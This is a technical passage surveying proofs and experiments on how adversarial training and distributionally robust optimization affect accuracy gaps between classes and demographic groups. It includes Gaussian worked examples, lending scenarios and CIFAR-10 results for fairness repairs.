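Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, keep the spread equal and let the class sizes differ. The majority is R times as large as the minority. If the centers are at +m and −m, where m is a list of numbers with one entry per feature, and every feature has a standard deviation of 1, their formulas for unaltered inputs reduce to

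minority error = Φ(−S + log R / 2N)

majority error = Φ(−S − log R / 2N)

S is the distance from the midpoint to either center, measured along the direction of the classifier's weights. For standard training, N is the length (norm) of m and equals S. Robust training against changes of up to ε per feature first shrinks each entry of m toward zero by ε, stopping at zero. N is then the length of the resulting vector, and the weights point in that vector's direction.

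Robust training therefore changes the errors in two ways. The first, the direction effect, raises the error of both classes. The standard classifier's weights point straight from one center to the other, which makes S as large as possible. Subtracting ε shrinks small entries by a larger fraction than large ones, so the weights turn away from that direction and S falls.

The norm effect comes from the other term, log R / 2N, which grows because N shrinks. This raises the minority's error and lowers the majority's. A classifier needs enough evidence to outweigh odds of R to 1 before it assigns a case to the minority. Each step from the midpoint toward the minority's center adds evidence in proportion to the distance between the centers. An attacker who can in effect pull the clusters together reduces the evidence each step adds, so the boundary has to lie deeper inside the minority's cluster.

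For L2 attacks, Dobriban and colleagues describe this as an increase in the imbalance. The best robust classifier places its boundary as if log R had been divided by 1 − ε/‖m‖, where ‖m‖ is the length of m. When ε is half that length, the effective log R doubles, so the boundary for a 4:1 ratio is where it would be for a 16:1 ratio without an attack.

Hu and colleagues prove that whenever R exceeds 1, the robust classifier has a larger accuracy disparity than the standard classifier. The extra disparity grows with R as long as neither class's error exceeds 50%. They also show that the equations for the robust weights have the same form as those for linear regression with a penalty on large weights, so a higher ε acts like a heavier penalty.

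### An example with 50% minority error

Hu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with 52 features. Four are strong, with centers at ±1, and 48 are weak, with centers at ±0.5. The attacker can change each feature by up to 0.75. R is e², or about 7.4, so the minority makes up 1/(1 + 7.4), or about 12%, of the population.

For the standard classifier, the squared length of m is 4 × 1² + 48 × 0.5² = 16, so S and N are both 4. No single weak feature separates the classes well, but together the weak features contribute 12 of the 16, or three quarters of the signal.

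An attacker can move a weak feature's center from +0.5 to −0.25, which is on the wrong side of the midpoint, so the robust classifier gives all 48 weak features a weight of zero. Each strong feature's center is still at 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 after the attack. N is therefore √(4 × 0.25²) = 0.5, and S, which depends on the original centers, is √(4 × 1²) = 2.

| | Standard classifier | Robust classifier |
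| --- | --- | --- |
| S | 4 | 2 |
| log R / 2N | 0.25 | 2 |
| Minority error | Φ(−3.75) = 0.009% | Φ(0) = 50% |
| Majority error | Φ(−4.25) = 0.001% | Φ(−4) = 0.003% |
| Average accuracy | 99.998% | 94.0% |
| Minority error under attack | 93% | 93% |
| Majority error under attack | 84% | 0.6% |
| Average accuracy under attack | 15% | 88.3% |

Out of 10,000 people, the robust classifier misclassifies about 596 of the 1,192 in the minority and probably nobody in the majority. The minority's error is 50%, but the average accuracy still looks good at 94% because the minority is only 12% of the population.

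If the classes had been the same size, the direction effect alone would have raised both errors only from 0.003% to 2.3%. The norm effect then raises the minority's error to 50% and lowers the majority's almost back to 0.003%.

The robust classifier raises average accuracy under attack from 15% to 88.3%, but a rule that assigned everyone to the majority would score 88.1% with or without an attack. The minority is exactly as exposed to attack as before.

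R affects only the position of the boundary, not the direction of the weights, so moving the boundary can undo the whole disparity. If an engineer puts it back at the midpoint, then on unaltered inputs both classes have an error of 2.3% and average accuracy rises from 94.0% to 97.7%. However, average accuracy under attack falls from 88.3% to 69%. In terms of the earlier comparison of cut-offs, the direction effect damages the classifier's ranking of cases, but the inequality comes entirely from the cut-off.

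The result depends heavily on the strength of the attack used in training. With the same features and ratio, training against changes of 0.25 gives a minority error of 0.02%, and training against changes of 0.5 gives 16%. The result also depends on the ratio, as the next table shows for ε = 0.75.

| Majority : minority | Robust classifier: minority error | Robust classifier: average accuracy | Minority error under attack, standard → robust |
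| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 : 1 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 89% → 31% |
| 3 : 1 | 18% | 95.3% | 92% → 73% |
| 7.4 : 1 | 50% | 94.0% | 93% → 93% |
| 20 : 1 | 84% | 96.0% | 95% → 99% |

Up to a ratio of 7.4, robust training makes the minority safer under attack, although it lowers the minority's ordinary accuracy by more as the ratio grows. Above 7.4, the minority is worse off both with and without an attack. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, prove that adversarial training leaves the minority less robust than standard training does at any ratio above 1. But they assume that all features are equally informative. The standard classifier then has no weak features for an attacker to exploit, so robust training can't help by reducing reliance on them, and only the norm effect remains. Which result applies better to a real dataset depends on how much standard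 models trained on it rely on weak features.

In the table, average accuracy falls and then recovers, while the minority's error rises throughout. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) gives the exact condition for this pattern. For a standard classifier, equal class sizes are the hardest case, because any imbalance makes guessing easier. Under the paper's condition, a robust classifier's accuracy instead falls as the classes become unequal, then rises once the minority is too small to have much effect on the average. An engineer who watched only the average would see an improvement between 7.4:1 and 20:1, even though the minority's error rises from 50% to 84%.

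### When robustness costs nothing

If the classes have equal sizes and equal spread, log R is zero and both errors are Φ(−S). Robust training can still raise both errors through the direction effect, but they stay equal.

Robustness sometimes involves no trade-off. An L2 attacker does the most damage by pushing each case straight toward the other class's center, which leaves the best direction for the weights unchanged. Dobriban and colleagues show that, with balanced classes, the best standard classifier is then also the best robust one. This doesn't help a minority class, because the norm effect returns whenever class sizes differ.

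The condition is much stricter when attackers can change every feature by up to ε. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove that with balanced classes and independent features of equal spread, a robust model loses no accuracy only if every informative feature separates the classes by the same amount, with each class's center at least ε from the midpoint. They consider such symmetry unimaginable in practice. But they also show that the loss is small when ε is small, since it grows with ε². For the 52 features above, with balanced classes and ε = 0.25, their bound puts the loss below 0.002 percentage points. They conclude that the much larger losses seen in practice may come from the training algorithms rather than from an unavoidable conflict between robustness and accuracy.

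*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to simplified transformers, the type of network behind language models. These models classify an input using examples supplied with it. Except in one special case, adversarial training lowers their ordinary accuracy by a fixed amount, even with unlimited examples. The theorem covers only overall accuracy, so it does not show how the loss is divided between the classes.

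### Heavy tails

The norm effect also depends on the thin tails of the Gaussian distribution. Hu and colleagues repeat their analysis for the Cauchy distribution, which has a similar shape in the middle but much heavier tails. About 6% of its values lie more than 10 units from the center, compared with practically none for a standard Gaussian.

If the imbalance is large enough, robust training doesn't change the disparity. Let Δ be the largest distance between the two centers on any one feature. When the imbalance ratio R is at least 2 + 4Δ², the best standard classifier and the best robust one both assign every input to the majority class, so both have an accuracy disparity of 100 points. When Δ is 2, this happens at ratios of 18:1 or more.

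If the centers are far apart and the imbalance is moderate, robust training reduces the disparity. For example, suppose there is a single feature, the majority's center is at −5 and the minority's at +5, the majority outnumbers the minority 4:1, and an attacker can change values by up to 2.5. The best standard cut-off is 1.74, which gives errors of 9.5% for the minority and 4.7% for the majority. The best robust cut-off is 0.99, which is closer to the majority's center and gives errors of 7.8% and 5.3%. The gap narrows from 4.8 to 2.5 percentage points, partly because the majority's error rises.

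The explanation again lies in how much evidence each step from the midpoint adds. Between two distant Cauchy centers, both curves are nearly flat, so a step toward the minority's center adds little. Robust training treats the centers as closer together, where the curves are steeper and a step adds more. The boundary can therefore offset the same odds of 4:1 with a smaller shift. Hu and colleagues prove that this happens, provided the best cut-offs are finite, when

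Δ² > (R + 1)² / (R(1 − κ)²)

where κ is the attack limit as a fraction of half the distance between the centers. In the example κ is 0.5, so any distance above 5 is enough.

Hu and colleagues found that on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the extra disparity from adversarial training grew with class imbalance, as the Gaussian theorem predicts. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the extra disparity almost disappeared at ratios of 5:1 and 10:1, because the standard model already misclassified nearly everything in the minority class. They measured more scatter in the photographs than in the digits and suspect that heavy tails are the cause.

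### More classes and unequal protection

With three classes, robust training can produce a classifier that never predicts one of them. Suppose a bank sorts applicants into defaulters, late payers and punctual payers, whose scores center on −2, 0 and +2, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Late payers make up 30% of applicants and the other two classes 35% each. The best standard classifier predicts "late" for scores between −0.92 and +0.92, and correctly classifies about 64% of late payers.

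If scores can change by up to 0.5, a late payer is safe only when more than 0.5 away from both ends of that interval. The formulas of Dobriban and colleagues give a robust error of 40% for the best classifier that keeps a "late" interval and 35% for one that never predicts "late". The best robust classifier therefore gets every late payer wrong, although they are almost a third of the applicants. Dobriban and colleagues prove that when the best robust classifier is chosen from those that divide the scores into intervals like this, its middle interval is either at least 2ε wide or absent. A slight change in class proportions can thus make a class disappear from the predictions.

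Exact results of this kind are rare for larger numbers of classes. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) takes a more general approach, using a matrix of the rates at which a model under attack mistakes each class for each other class. The worst class's error is the largest column total, a standard norm that theorists know how to bound.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, use the theory to look for a remedy. They again study two Gaussian clusters with strong and weak features, and train each class against a different attack limit. They prove that a larger limit for the minority can cancel the imbalance exactly, so that the two classes have equal error under attack and also equal error without one. The required difference between the limits grows roughly with the square root of log R.

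The theorem requires the majority's limit to stay below a ceiling that falls as the imbalance grows. For a classifier that uses only the four strong features in Hu and colleagues' example, the ceiling is 0.26 at a ratio of 3:1, and at 7.4:1 no positive limit meets the requirement. Moving the cut-off would equalize the errors at any ratio. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, after making the classes uneven. Robust accuracy on the rarer classes rose from 13.3% with basic adversarial training to 16.3% with their method.

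### From classes to groups of people

None of these theorems covers demographic groups, such as age bands or ethnic minorities. Hu and colleagues list extending the theory to such groups as future work. We can still calculate what their example would imply for a lender if we assume that qualified people from different groups look alike in the data.

Suppose the small class is the qualified applicants. Group A has 900 applicants, of whom 99 (11%) are qualified, and group B has 100, of whom 20 are qualified. Qualified applicants therefore make up 11.9% of the total, as in the example. The standard classifier is right about nearly everyone. The robust classifier rejects half of the qualified applicants in each group, which lowers accuracy to 94.5% in A and 90% in B and creates an accuracy disparity of 4.5 points.

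The equal-opportunity difference stays at zero, since both groups have a true-positive rate of 50%. The demographic-parity difference halves. The standard classifier approves 11% of A and 20% of B, while the robust one approves 5.5% and 10%, because qualified people in both groups lost approvals and nobody else gained any. A theorem that proves a larger gap between classes can therefore imply a larger, equal or smaller gap between groups, depending on the measure. If qualified people looked different from group to group, the true-positive rates could also differ, and either group could have the higher rate. Rivas and Frank note that, on real income records, adversarial training can make a classifier harder to fool without changing the existing gap between groups.

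## Proofs about guarding against the worst distribution

Adversarial training changes each input but not how often each kind of case occurs. A common form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO) changes only how often each case occurs, keeping its features and label fixed. Two papers at the same 2018 conference proved results about this form of DRO that seem incompatible. One proved that training with it limits the loss for minority groups that nobody has identified. The other proved that, in classification, its objective ranks models in the same order as the standard training objective.

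### An adversary who reweights the data

Early work on DRO guarded against every distribution in a set, such as all those with a given mean and variance. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so such sets always include implausible ones. Researchers later used sets of all distributions within a chosen distance, called the radius, of the training data.

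The f-divergences are one family of such distances. Suppose an adversary gives each training record a multiplier r, so that a record with r = 5 counts five times and one with r = 0 drops out. The multipliers must average 1, and the average of f(r) must not exceed the radius, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The chi-square divergence uses f(r) = (r − 1)², and the Kullback-Leibler divergence uses f(r) = r log r. The adversary can't add or edit records, so the best strategy is to raise the multipliers of the records with the highest losses. Training minimizes the largest reweighted loss the adversary can produce.

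For the chi-square divergence, the outcome has a short formula, as long as no multiplier would have to fall below zero:

worst-case loss = average loss + √radius × standard deviation of the losses

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a simpler, related measure. The adversary chooses which records to keep, up to a fixed share of the data, and discards the rest, so the worst-case loss is the average over the records with the highest losses. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) describes CVaR as a limiting case of DRO over a family of divergences.

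### A bound for groups nobody has identified

The adversary doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, had in mind services such as speech recognizers, whose operators rarely know which users have which accent. Suppose a group makes up a share π of the users. To turn the whole population into that group alone, no record needs a multiplier above 1/π. If the budget allows this reweighting, the group's own distribution lies in the uncertainty set, so the worst-case loss can't be lower than the group's loss. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this is so when

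radius = (1/π − 1)²

The radius is 16 for a 20% group, 81 for a 10% group and 9,801 for a 1% group. If the worst-case loss at radius 16 is below some level, so is the loss for every group of at least 20%, including groups nobody thought of.

These radii are larger than they need to be, because the proof treats every record as if it had the highest multiplier. If a fifth of the records get r = 5 and the others get r = 0, the average of (r − 1)² is only 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1 = 4, so a radius of 4 is enough. By the same calculation, a 10% group needs a radius of 9. With a radius of 16, the adversary can concentrate on as little as 1/17 of the data, or 5.9%, and with a radius of 81, on 1.2%. CVaR, the average loss over the worst share π of the data, avoids this excess. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves that the worst group's loss is at most CVaR, and that CVaR is at most the chi-square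 worst case at Hashimoto and colleagues' radius. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) minimizes CVaR for that reason.

The bound is exact if everyone within a group has the same loss. In the earlier lending example, the first model has a loss of 0.1 on the 90% majority and 0.5 on the 10% minority, and the second has losses of 0.2 and 0.3. The worst tenth of the data is then the minority, so the models' worst-case losses are 0.5 and 0.3. DRO picks the second model, as group DRO does, but without using any record of who is in the minority.

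It can also be very loose. Suppose 100 of the 900 people in the majority have a loss of 2 and the other 800 have none, while everyone in the minority has a loss of 0.5. The majority's average loss is 0.22, so the minority is worse off. But the worst tenth of the data consists of those 100 people in the majority, so training tries to reduce their losses instead of the minority's. Hashimoto and colleagues describe this as the worst case for their method, where a group that does well on average includes a badly served subset about as large as the smallest group.

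### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues wanted the bound because a small disparity can grow. In their model, a service retrains on its current users in every round, and users whom it serves badly tend to leave. If n is the number of users in group g, R their average loss, ν(R) the fraction who stay and b the number of newcomers, then

n_g(next round) = n_g · ν(R_g) + b_g

Suppose the loss is the error rate, and the fraction of a group's users who leave each round equals that rate. If two groups each gain 100 users per round, one with a constant error rate of 10% settles at 1,000 users, and one with a constant error rate of 20% settles at 500. The smaller group then counts for less in the next round of standard training, so its error rate is likely to rise further.

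This can happen even when the groups start out equal. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, half of the users want the answer −1 and half want +1. The loss is the squared distance from the model's single answer, and a fraction e^(−R) of each group stays. The model answers 0, the average, so both groups have a loss of 1. If chance raises one group's share to 52%, the answer moves to 0.04, that group's loss falls to 0.92 and the other's rises to 1.08. After one round the share is about 52.2%, and it keeps growing until the model in effect serves only one group. A rule that minimized the worse of the two losses would keep answering 0.

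The same thing happened in a simulated classification task with two groups, where the best straight boundary for either group did no better than chance on the other. Under standard training, one group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs, while with DRO it stayed at about 80%.

Another theorem gives a limit on a group's loss that keeps its share of users from falling below a chosen minimum over time. Suppose again that the fraction who leave equals the error rate, that no group keeps more than 95% of its users in a round, and that the minority supplies 30% of newcomers. To guarantee the minority a share above 20%, the theorem requires that its error rate be at most 0.05 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 7.5%. DRO ensures this if the worst-case error is at most 7.5%, but at a radius of 16 that requires an average error of about 0.035%. The minority's share may stay above 20% even when the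 average error is much higher, and Hashimoto and colleagues concede that the theorem's condition is hard to verify in practice.

They also ran a more modest test with people. They trained text-completion systems on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, mixed in five proportions, and paid crowdworkers to retype tweets with them. From about 1,000 questionnaires, they estimated how the two user groups would change over time. DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 70% to 85%, but made results slightly worse for the majority. Workers were grouped by the dialect of the tweets they were assigned, which they may not have spoken themselves. Their comments also suggest that they valued help with slang more than with common words, a preference the training loss doesn't measure.

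### With right-or-wrong losses, only the error rate counts

Users of a classifier usually care about its error rate, which is the average of the 0-1 loss (1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one). For this loss, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that the worst-case risk over any f-divergence set ranks classifiers in the same order as the error rate, as long as the worst-case risk is below 1. Once it reaches 1 for some classifier, it is also 1 for every classifier with a higher error rate, so it does not distinguish between them.

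The proof starts from the fact that the classifier gets each record either wrong or right. If the adversary gives different multipliers to two records of the same kind, replacing both with their average leaves the total loss the same and, because f is convex, does not increase the f-divergence. The adversary can therefore do just as much damage with one multiplier for all the wrong records and one for all the right ones. That damage depends only on how many records are wrong, not on whose they are.

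The worst-case error is easy to calculate under conditional value at risk (CVaR). Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 800 in group A and 200 in group B, and the adversary may concentrate on any 20% of them. If a classifier makes 100 errors, the adversary picks those 100 people and 100 others, so the worst-case error is 50%. In general, the worst-case error is the average error divided by the share of people the adversary may pick, capped at 100%.

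| Classifier | Errors in A | Errors in B | Average error | Worst group's error | Worst case over any 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors spread evenly | 80 | 20 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| All errors in B | 0 | 100 | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Errors spread evenly, ten more in total | 88 | 22 | 11% | 11% | 55% |

The first two classifiers have the same worst-case error, although the second gets half of group B wrong. The third is far more accurate on group B than the second, but it has the highest worst-case error, so DRO would not select it. With a chi-square radius of 16, all three would have a worst-case error of 100%, because the adversary could put all the weight on the errors of any classifier that is wrong more than 5.9% of the time.

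Hu, Niu and colleagues call this outcome too pessimistic, which fits the complaint that robust methods guard against implausible cases. The adversary can build a population largely from people the classifier gets wrong, whoever they are, and no real change in the mix of applicants would do that. As a result, an engineer who chooses a model's settings by worst-case error will end up with the settings that have the lowest average error.

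Zhai and colleagues show in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that choosing among classifiers at random can lower the worst-case error. Suppose a lender has five classifiers that are each right 90% of the time, and at least four of the five are right about every applicant. If the lender picks one at random for each application, the average error is still 10%, but no applicant faces more than a 20% risk of a wrong answer. The error on the worst-off 10% of applicants therefore falls from 100% with a single classifier to 20%. A bank might still find it hard to defend random selection to its customers.

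### Why trainable losses don't solve the problem

The 0-1 loss is hard to minimize because a small change in the weights usually changes none of the model's answers. Engineers therefore train with a surrogate, such as the logistic loss, which falls smoothly as the model becomes more confident in the right answer. Surrogate losses differ from record to record, so one might expect the adversary to find the minority after all.

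Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) doesn't help when the model is sufficiently flexible and the data distribution is fully known. Hu, Niu and colleagues prove that DRO with the usual surrogate losses then still has a solution that gives the same answers as the classifier with the lowest average error. Suppose 70% of the applicants who submit a certain form repay, and the robust model predicts default for that form. The repayers then have the higher loss, so the adversary can increase the total loss by moving weight from the defaulters to the repayers. But once the repayers have most of the weight, predicting repayment gives a lower loss, so predicting default can't be an equilibrium.

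With limited data and an ordinary model, the result is weaker. Any solution that DRO training can reach is also a solution of standard training with a steeper loss, one that reacts more strongly to records the model gets badly wrong. Under the logistic loss, a record far on the wrong side of the boundary, at a score of −5, affects training about twice as much as one on the boundary. Under the exponential loss, which is steeper, it has about 148 times the effect. For a limited class of models, such as those with straight boundaries, a steeper loss can still move the boundary. The theorem doesn't establish whether it moves toward a minority or toward a few mislabeled records.

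Very flexible networks can fit every training record. The loss is then zero under every reweighting, so the adversary cannot raise it. *Contextures* (2025) concludes that DRO and reweighting may not improve on standard training unless engineers also stop training early, strongly constrain the network's weights or change the loss.

The steeper-loss theorem also covers tasks such as predicting a house price, but its consequences differ there because training and evaluation can use the same graded loss. A steeper loss may therefore give the robustness that DRO is designed for, though it can also make training extremely sensitive to outliers.

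### Outliers gain weight

An outlier is a record that doesn't fit the rest of the data, often because someone mislabeled it. Outliers tend to have high losses, so the adversary raises their multipliers. If 2% of the records have wrong labels and all of them are among the tenth with the highest losses, they make up 20% of the records CVaR trains on.

In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues tested this explanation on the COMPAS data. On the original 5,049 training records, the DRO models' accuracy jumped up and down during training and was lower than that of standard training. They then repeatedly trained a standard model and removed the 200 records with the highest loss, until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining records, DRO performed well and was stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, standard training got slightly worse and DRO got much worse.

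Their remedy ignores a small fraction of the records with the highest losses and then guards against the worst share of the rest. The table gives its worst-group accuracy on COMPAS, on CelebA (celebrity photographs, in which the model detects blond hair) and on CivilComments (online comments, which the model classifies as toxic or not).

| Dataset | Standard training | CVaR | CVaR with trimming |
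| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

Plain CVaR thus helped the worst group on one of the three datasets, where average accuracy fell from 95% to 83%. For all methods, the researchers used group labels to choose among the trained models, but not to train them. They tried several ways of choosing without them and found none satisfactory.

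The best settings also had little to do with the theory. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the data, so Hashimoto and colleagues' formula gives a radius of about 15,000. In one comparison, the trimmed methods did best when they guarded against the worst 25% of the data, which gives no guarantee for a group that makes up 0.8%.

Trimming raises a fairness problem, because a small group that the model serves badly looks much like a set of outliers. Hashimoto and colleagues had left open whether a method can be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers. Zhai and colleagues answer that it can, and prove a bound on the worst group's loss. But the bound is weak for small groups. If 1% of the data are outliers, it is informative only for groups that make up more than about 9% of the data. For smaller groups, it is higher than the limit that already follows from the theorem's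 assumption about the average squared loss.

### How a bound can hold and still not help

The two results from 2018 are compatible. In the table of three classifiers, Hashimoto and colleagues' kind of bound holds in every row, since group B's error never exceeds the worst-case error. A classifier that makes 100 errors in total can get at most 100 of B's 200 members wrong. Lowering the total lowers this limit, and standard training lowers the total as far as possible, so it provides the best guarantee of this kind, but its errors may still fall on B.

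Hashimoto and colleagues accept the point about 0-1 losses but reply that the bound is still valid, and nearly tight in some problems. It is tighter when losses vary much more between groups than within them, as in the example with answers of −1 and +1. The records with the highest losses then come mostly from the worst-off group, and training on them helps that group. With 0-1 losses, each group usually includes some people with a loss of 0 and some with a loss of 1, so the adversary selects records with a loss of 1 from all groups.

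For the same reason, Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions. The "minority" that the adversary finds may differ from the groups who have suffered discrimination. Improving the worst case also may not narrow the gaps that fairness audits measure. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, cites experiments in which methods of this kind did not improve demographic parity, though some of them brought groups' true-positive and false-positive rates closer together.

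### Choosing a smaller set

Hu, Niu and colleagues trace the pessimism partly to the adversary's freedom to give every record its own multiplier. They propose that the user sort the records into categories, for instance by place or date of collection, and that all records in a category share one multiplier. For moderate radii, the chi-square formula becomes

worst-case risk = average risk + √radius × standard deviation of the categories' risks

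The score now depends on which categories the errors fall in. With groups A and B as the categories and a radius of 4, the three classifiers in the table score 10%, 50% and 11%, which are their worst-group errors. Group DRO is the same method without the budget.

In an experiment on census income data, with the two income classes as the categories, standard training and unrestricted DRO both had a worst-case error of 30.4% under changes in the class proportions. The version with shared multipliers reduced this to 19.1% but raised average error from 15.3% to 18.7%. Unrestricted DRO had a higher worst-case error than standard training in nine of twelve such comparisons. The shared-multiplier version requires someone to name the categories in advance, which Hashimoto and colleagues wanted to avoid.

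Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024) defend DRO more generally in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*. They prove that, when an adversary has partly corrupted the data, a certain DRO set is the smallest that still contains the true distribution with a required reliability. Yet even this set is huge, because it allows the adversary to move a few percent of the probability to any single point. If losses have no upper limit, the worst-case loss is infinite. They attribute this conservatism to assuming nothing about the true distribution, rather than to DRO itself. If one knows, for example, that the data follow a bell curve with an unknown center, one can rule out a lump of probability far from the rest, and DRO no longer emphasizes the records with the largest losses.

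This reply works well for measurement errors but less well for minorities. A small group whose data differ from everyone else's also forms a separate cluster, which an analyst who assumes a single bell curve would treat as corrupted data. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that assumptions about the distribution are often hard to justify in practice.

Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, assume less. They use part of the data to find a region that contains nearly all cases, and the adversary may add a fraction ε of arbitrary cases only inside it. The worst-case loss is then (1 − ε) times the average loss in the region plus ε times the highest loss there. They combined this with group DRO and trained simple linear classifiers on CivilComments. Standard training gave a worst-group accuracy of 2% and an average accuracy of 89%, compared with 23% and 84%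 for CVaR, 46% and 77% for group DRO, and 52% and 83% for the combined method. Zhai and colleagues found no gain from CVaR when they trained a large language network on the same dataset. The gain here fits the theory, because a linear classifier can't fit every case, so a steeper loss can change which cases it fits. Removing the training records outside the region did not alone improve group DRO, so the combined method's gain probably came from the added cases.

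Others fit the shape of the set to the decision. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) learns flat-sided sets that are tight in the directions that most affect the cost. A set that is too large can lead a power company to build plants it doesn't need, but one that is too small may leave out what actually happens. Robustness to one set also doesn't guarantee robustness to another. In a numerical example in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), a decision that was robust to one uncertainty set was less robust than the non-robust decision when judged by another set.

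## Experiments with adversarial training: image classes and groups of people

The proofs about adversarial training predict wider gaps between classes when one class is rarer or more spread out than another. Most experiments use photographs of animals and vehicles, and in these experiments the gaps widen even when all classes are the same size. Only a few experiments use records of people, and the results depend on the measure used and the strength of the attack.

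### Cats and cars

Xu and colleagues trained the same network twice on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally large classes of photographs. They used standard training once and adversarial training once, against an attacker who can change every color value in an image by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the error rates for the two hardest and the two easiest classes.

| Class | Standard training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training, under attack |
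| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |

On unattacked images, the gap between cats and cars grew from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so the margin of error for each rate is 3 points or less, too small for the choice of test images to explain the change. (Elsewhere the paper gives 32.8% for cats.) Under attack, the standard model got every image in these classes wrong, so it had no gap. The adversarially trained model got about two thirds of the attacked cars right but only a sixth of the cats.

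On unattacked images, the gap in error rates grew in percentage points but not as a ratio. The error rates for cats and cars both roughly tripled under adversarial training, so the rate for cats went from 6.3 times the rate for cars to 5.7 times. Xu and colleagues consider whether the gap widens only because the model gets worse overall. They argue against this with their Gaussian example, in which the gap widens although average accuracy barely changes. In the photographs, average error rose from around 7% to 15.5%, so it is hard to rule out the overall decline as the cause there.

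Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, tested how general the pattern is. They fixed their plan after preliminary tests and before the main experiments. For each model, they listed how far each class's accuracy was above or below the average, then compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same pattern. The similarity between different network designs was always above 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.88 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Changing the training settings made even less difference. Adversarially trained networks had much the same hard classes as standard ones, but their class accuracies usually deviated more from the average. Benz and colleagues conclude that the gaps come from the data, not the network's design.

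### Why cats do badly

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) suspected that accuracy is low on a class when another class looks like it, as dogs look like cats. In *DAFA*, they tested this by training one robust network to tell cats from four other kinds of animal and another to tell the same cats from four non-animal classes. Cats were the hardest class in the first task and the easiest in the second.

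Lee and colleagues also compared all ten classes of CIFAR-10. Classes that were further from the others on average had higher robust accuracy, while a class's spread showed no clear relation to its accuracy. In Xu and colleagues' Gaussian proof, unequal spread causes the accuracy gap. Ten classes are a small sample, but the comparison is evidence against unequal spread as the main explanation for these photographs. Distance and spread can also be combined in one explanation. Lee and colleagues prove that when two clusters have unequal spread, the accuracy gap grows as the clusters move closer together, as they in effect do under attack.

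### Repairs and their cost

Xu and colleagues proposed the first repair, called Fair Robust Learning. It splits each class's error under attack into two parts. The first part comes from images that the model gets wrong even without an attack. The second comes from images that the model gets right but that an attack can make it misclassify, and is called the boundary error because these images lie close to the model's decision boundary. The engineer sets a limit for each part, for example that no class may be more than 5 percentage points worse than the average.

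Training starts from an adversarially trained network. After each round, the engineer measures ordinary error and boundary error on 300 held-out images per class. If a class has too many ordinary errors, those errors count for more in the next round. If its boundary error is too high, the engineer can give that error more weight or train the class against stronger attacks. In a test on images of deer, both methods reduced the boundary error, but only the extra weight raised the ordinary error.

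On CIFAR-10, the reweighting version lowered the worst class's ordinary error from 33.8% to 22.5%, while the average rose only from 15.5% to 16.0%. The worst class's error under attack fell from 82.7% to 73.3%. Combining extra weight with stronger attacks reduced that error to 69.5% but raised average ordinary error to 17.0%. Neither version met the 5-point limit on the test images. The worst class's ordinary error was 6.5 points above the average with reweighting alone and 9.8 points above with the combined version.

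On a dataset of house numbers, every version of the repair lowered ordinary error, both on average and for the worst class. Some of that gain may come from extra training, because the repair continues training a finished network.

Lee and colleagues' method, distance-aware training, takes account of which classes resemble each other. It first measures the average probabilities that the network assigns to all the classes when shown images of each one. Suppose the network gives images of cats a 50% probability of being cats, 20% of being dogs and 2% of being trucks, and gives the correct class 60% for dogs and 80% for trucks. Every class starts with a weight of 1. For each pair, the method moves weight from the easier class to the harder one. The amount is the harder class's probability of being mistaken for the easier one, multiplied by the easier class's probability of being recognized. The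 cat class therefore gains 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 from dogs, but only 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 from trucks. The method then multiplies both the ordinary loss for each class and the attack limit used in training by the class's final weight.

They compared this method with four earlier ones, all added to TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training that penalizes a network for answering differently after an image is altered. On CIFAR-10, TRADES alone had a robust accuracy of 49.8% on average and 21.3% in the worst class. Distance-aware training raised the worst class to 30.5% and lowered the average to 49.1%, while average accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.0% to 81.6%. Fair Robust Learning raised the worst class to 25.8% but reduced average robust accuracy by about 5 points, and one of the other methods lowered accuracy in the worst class.

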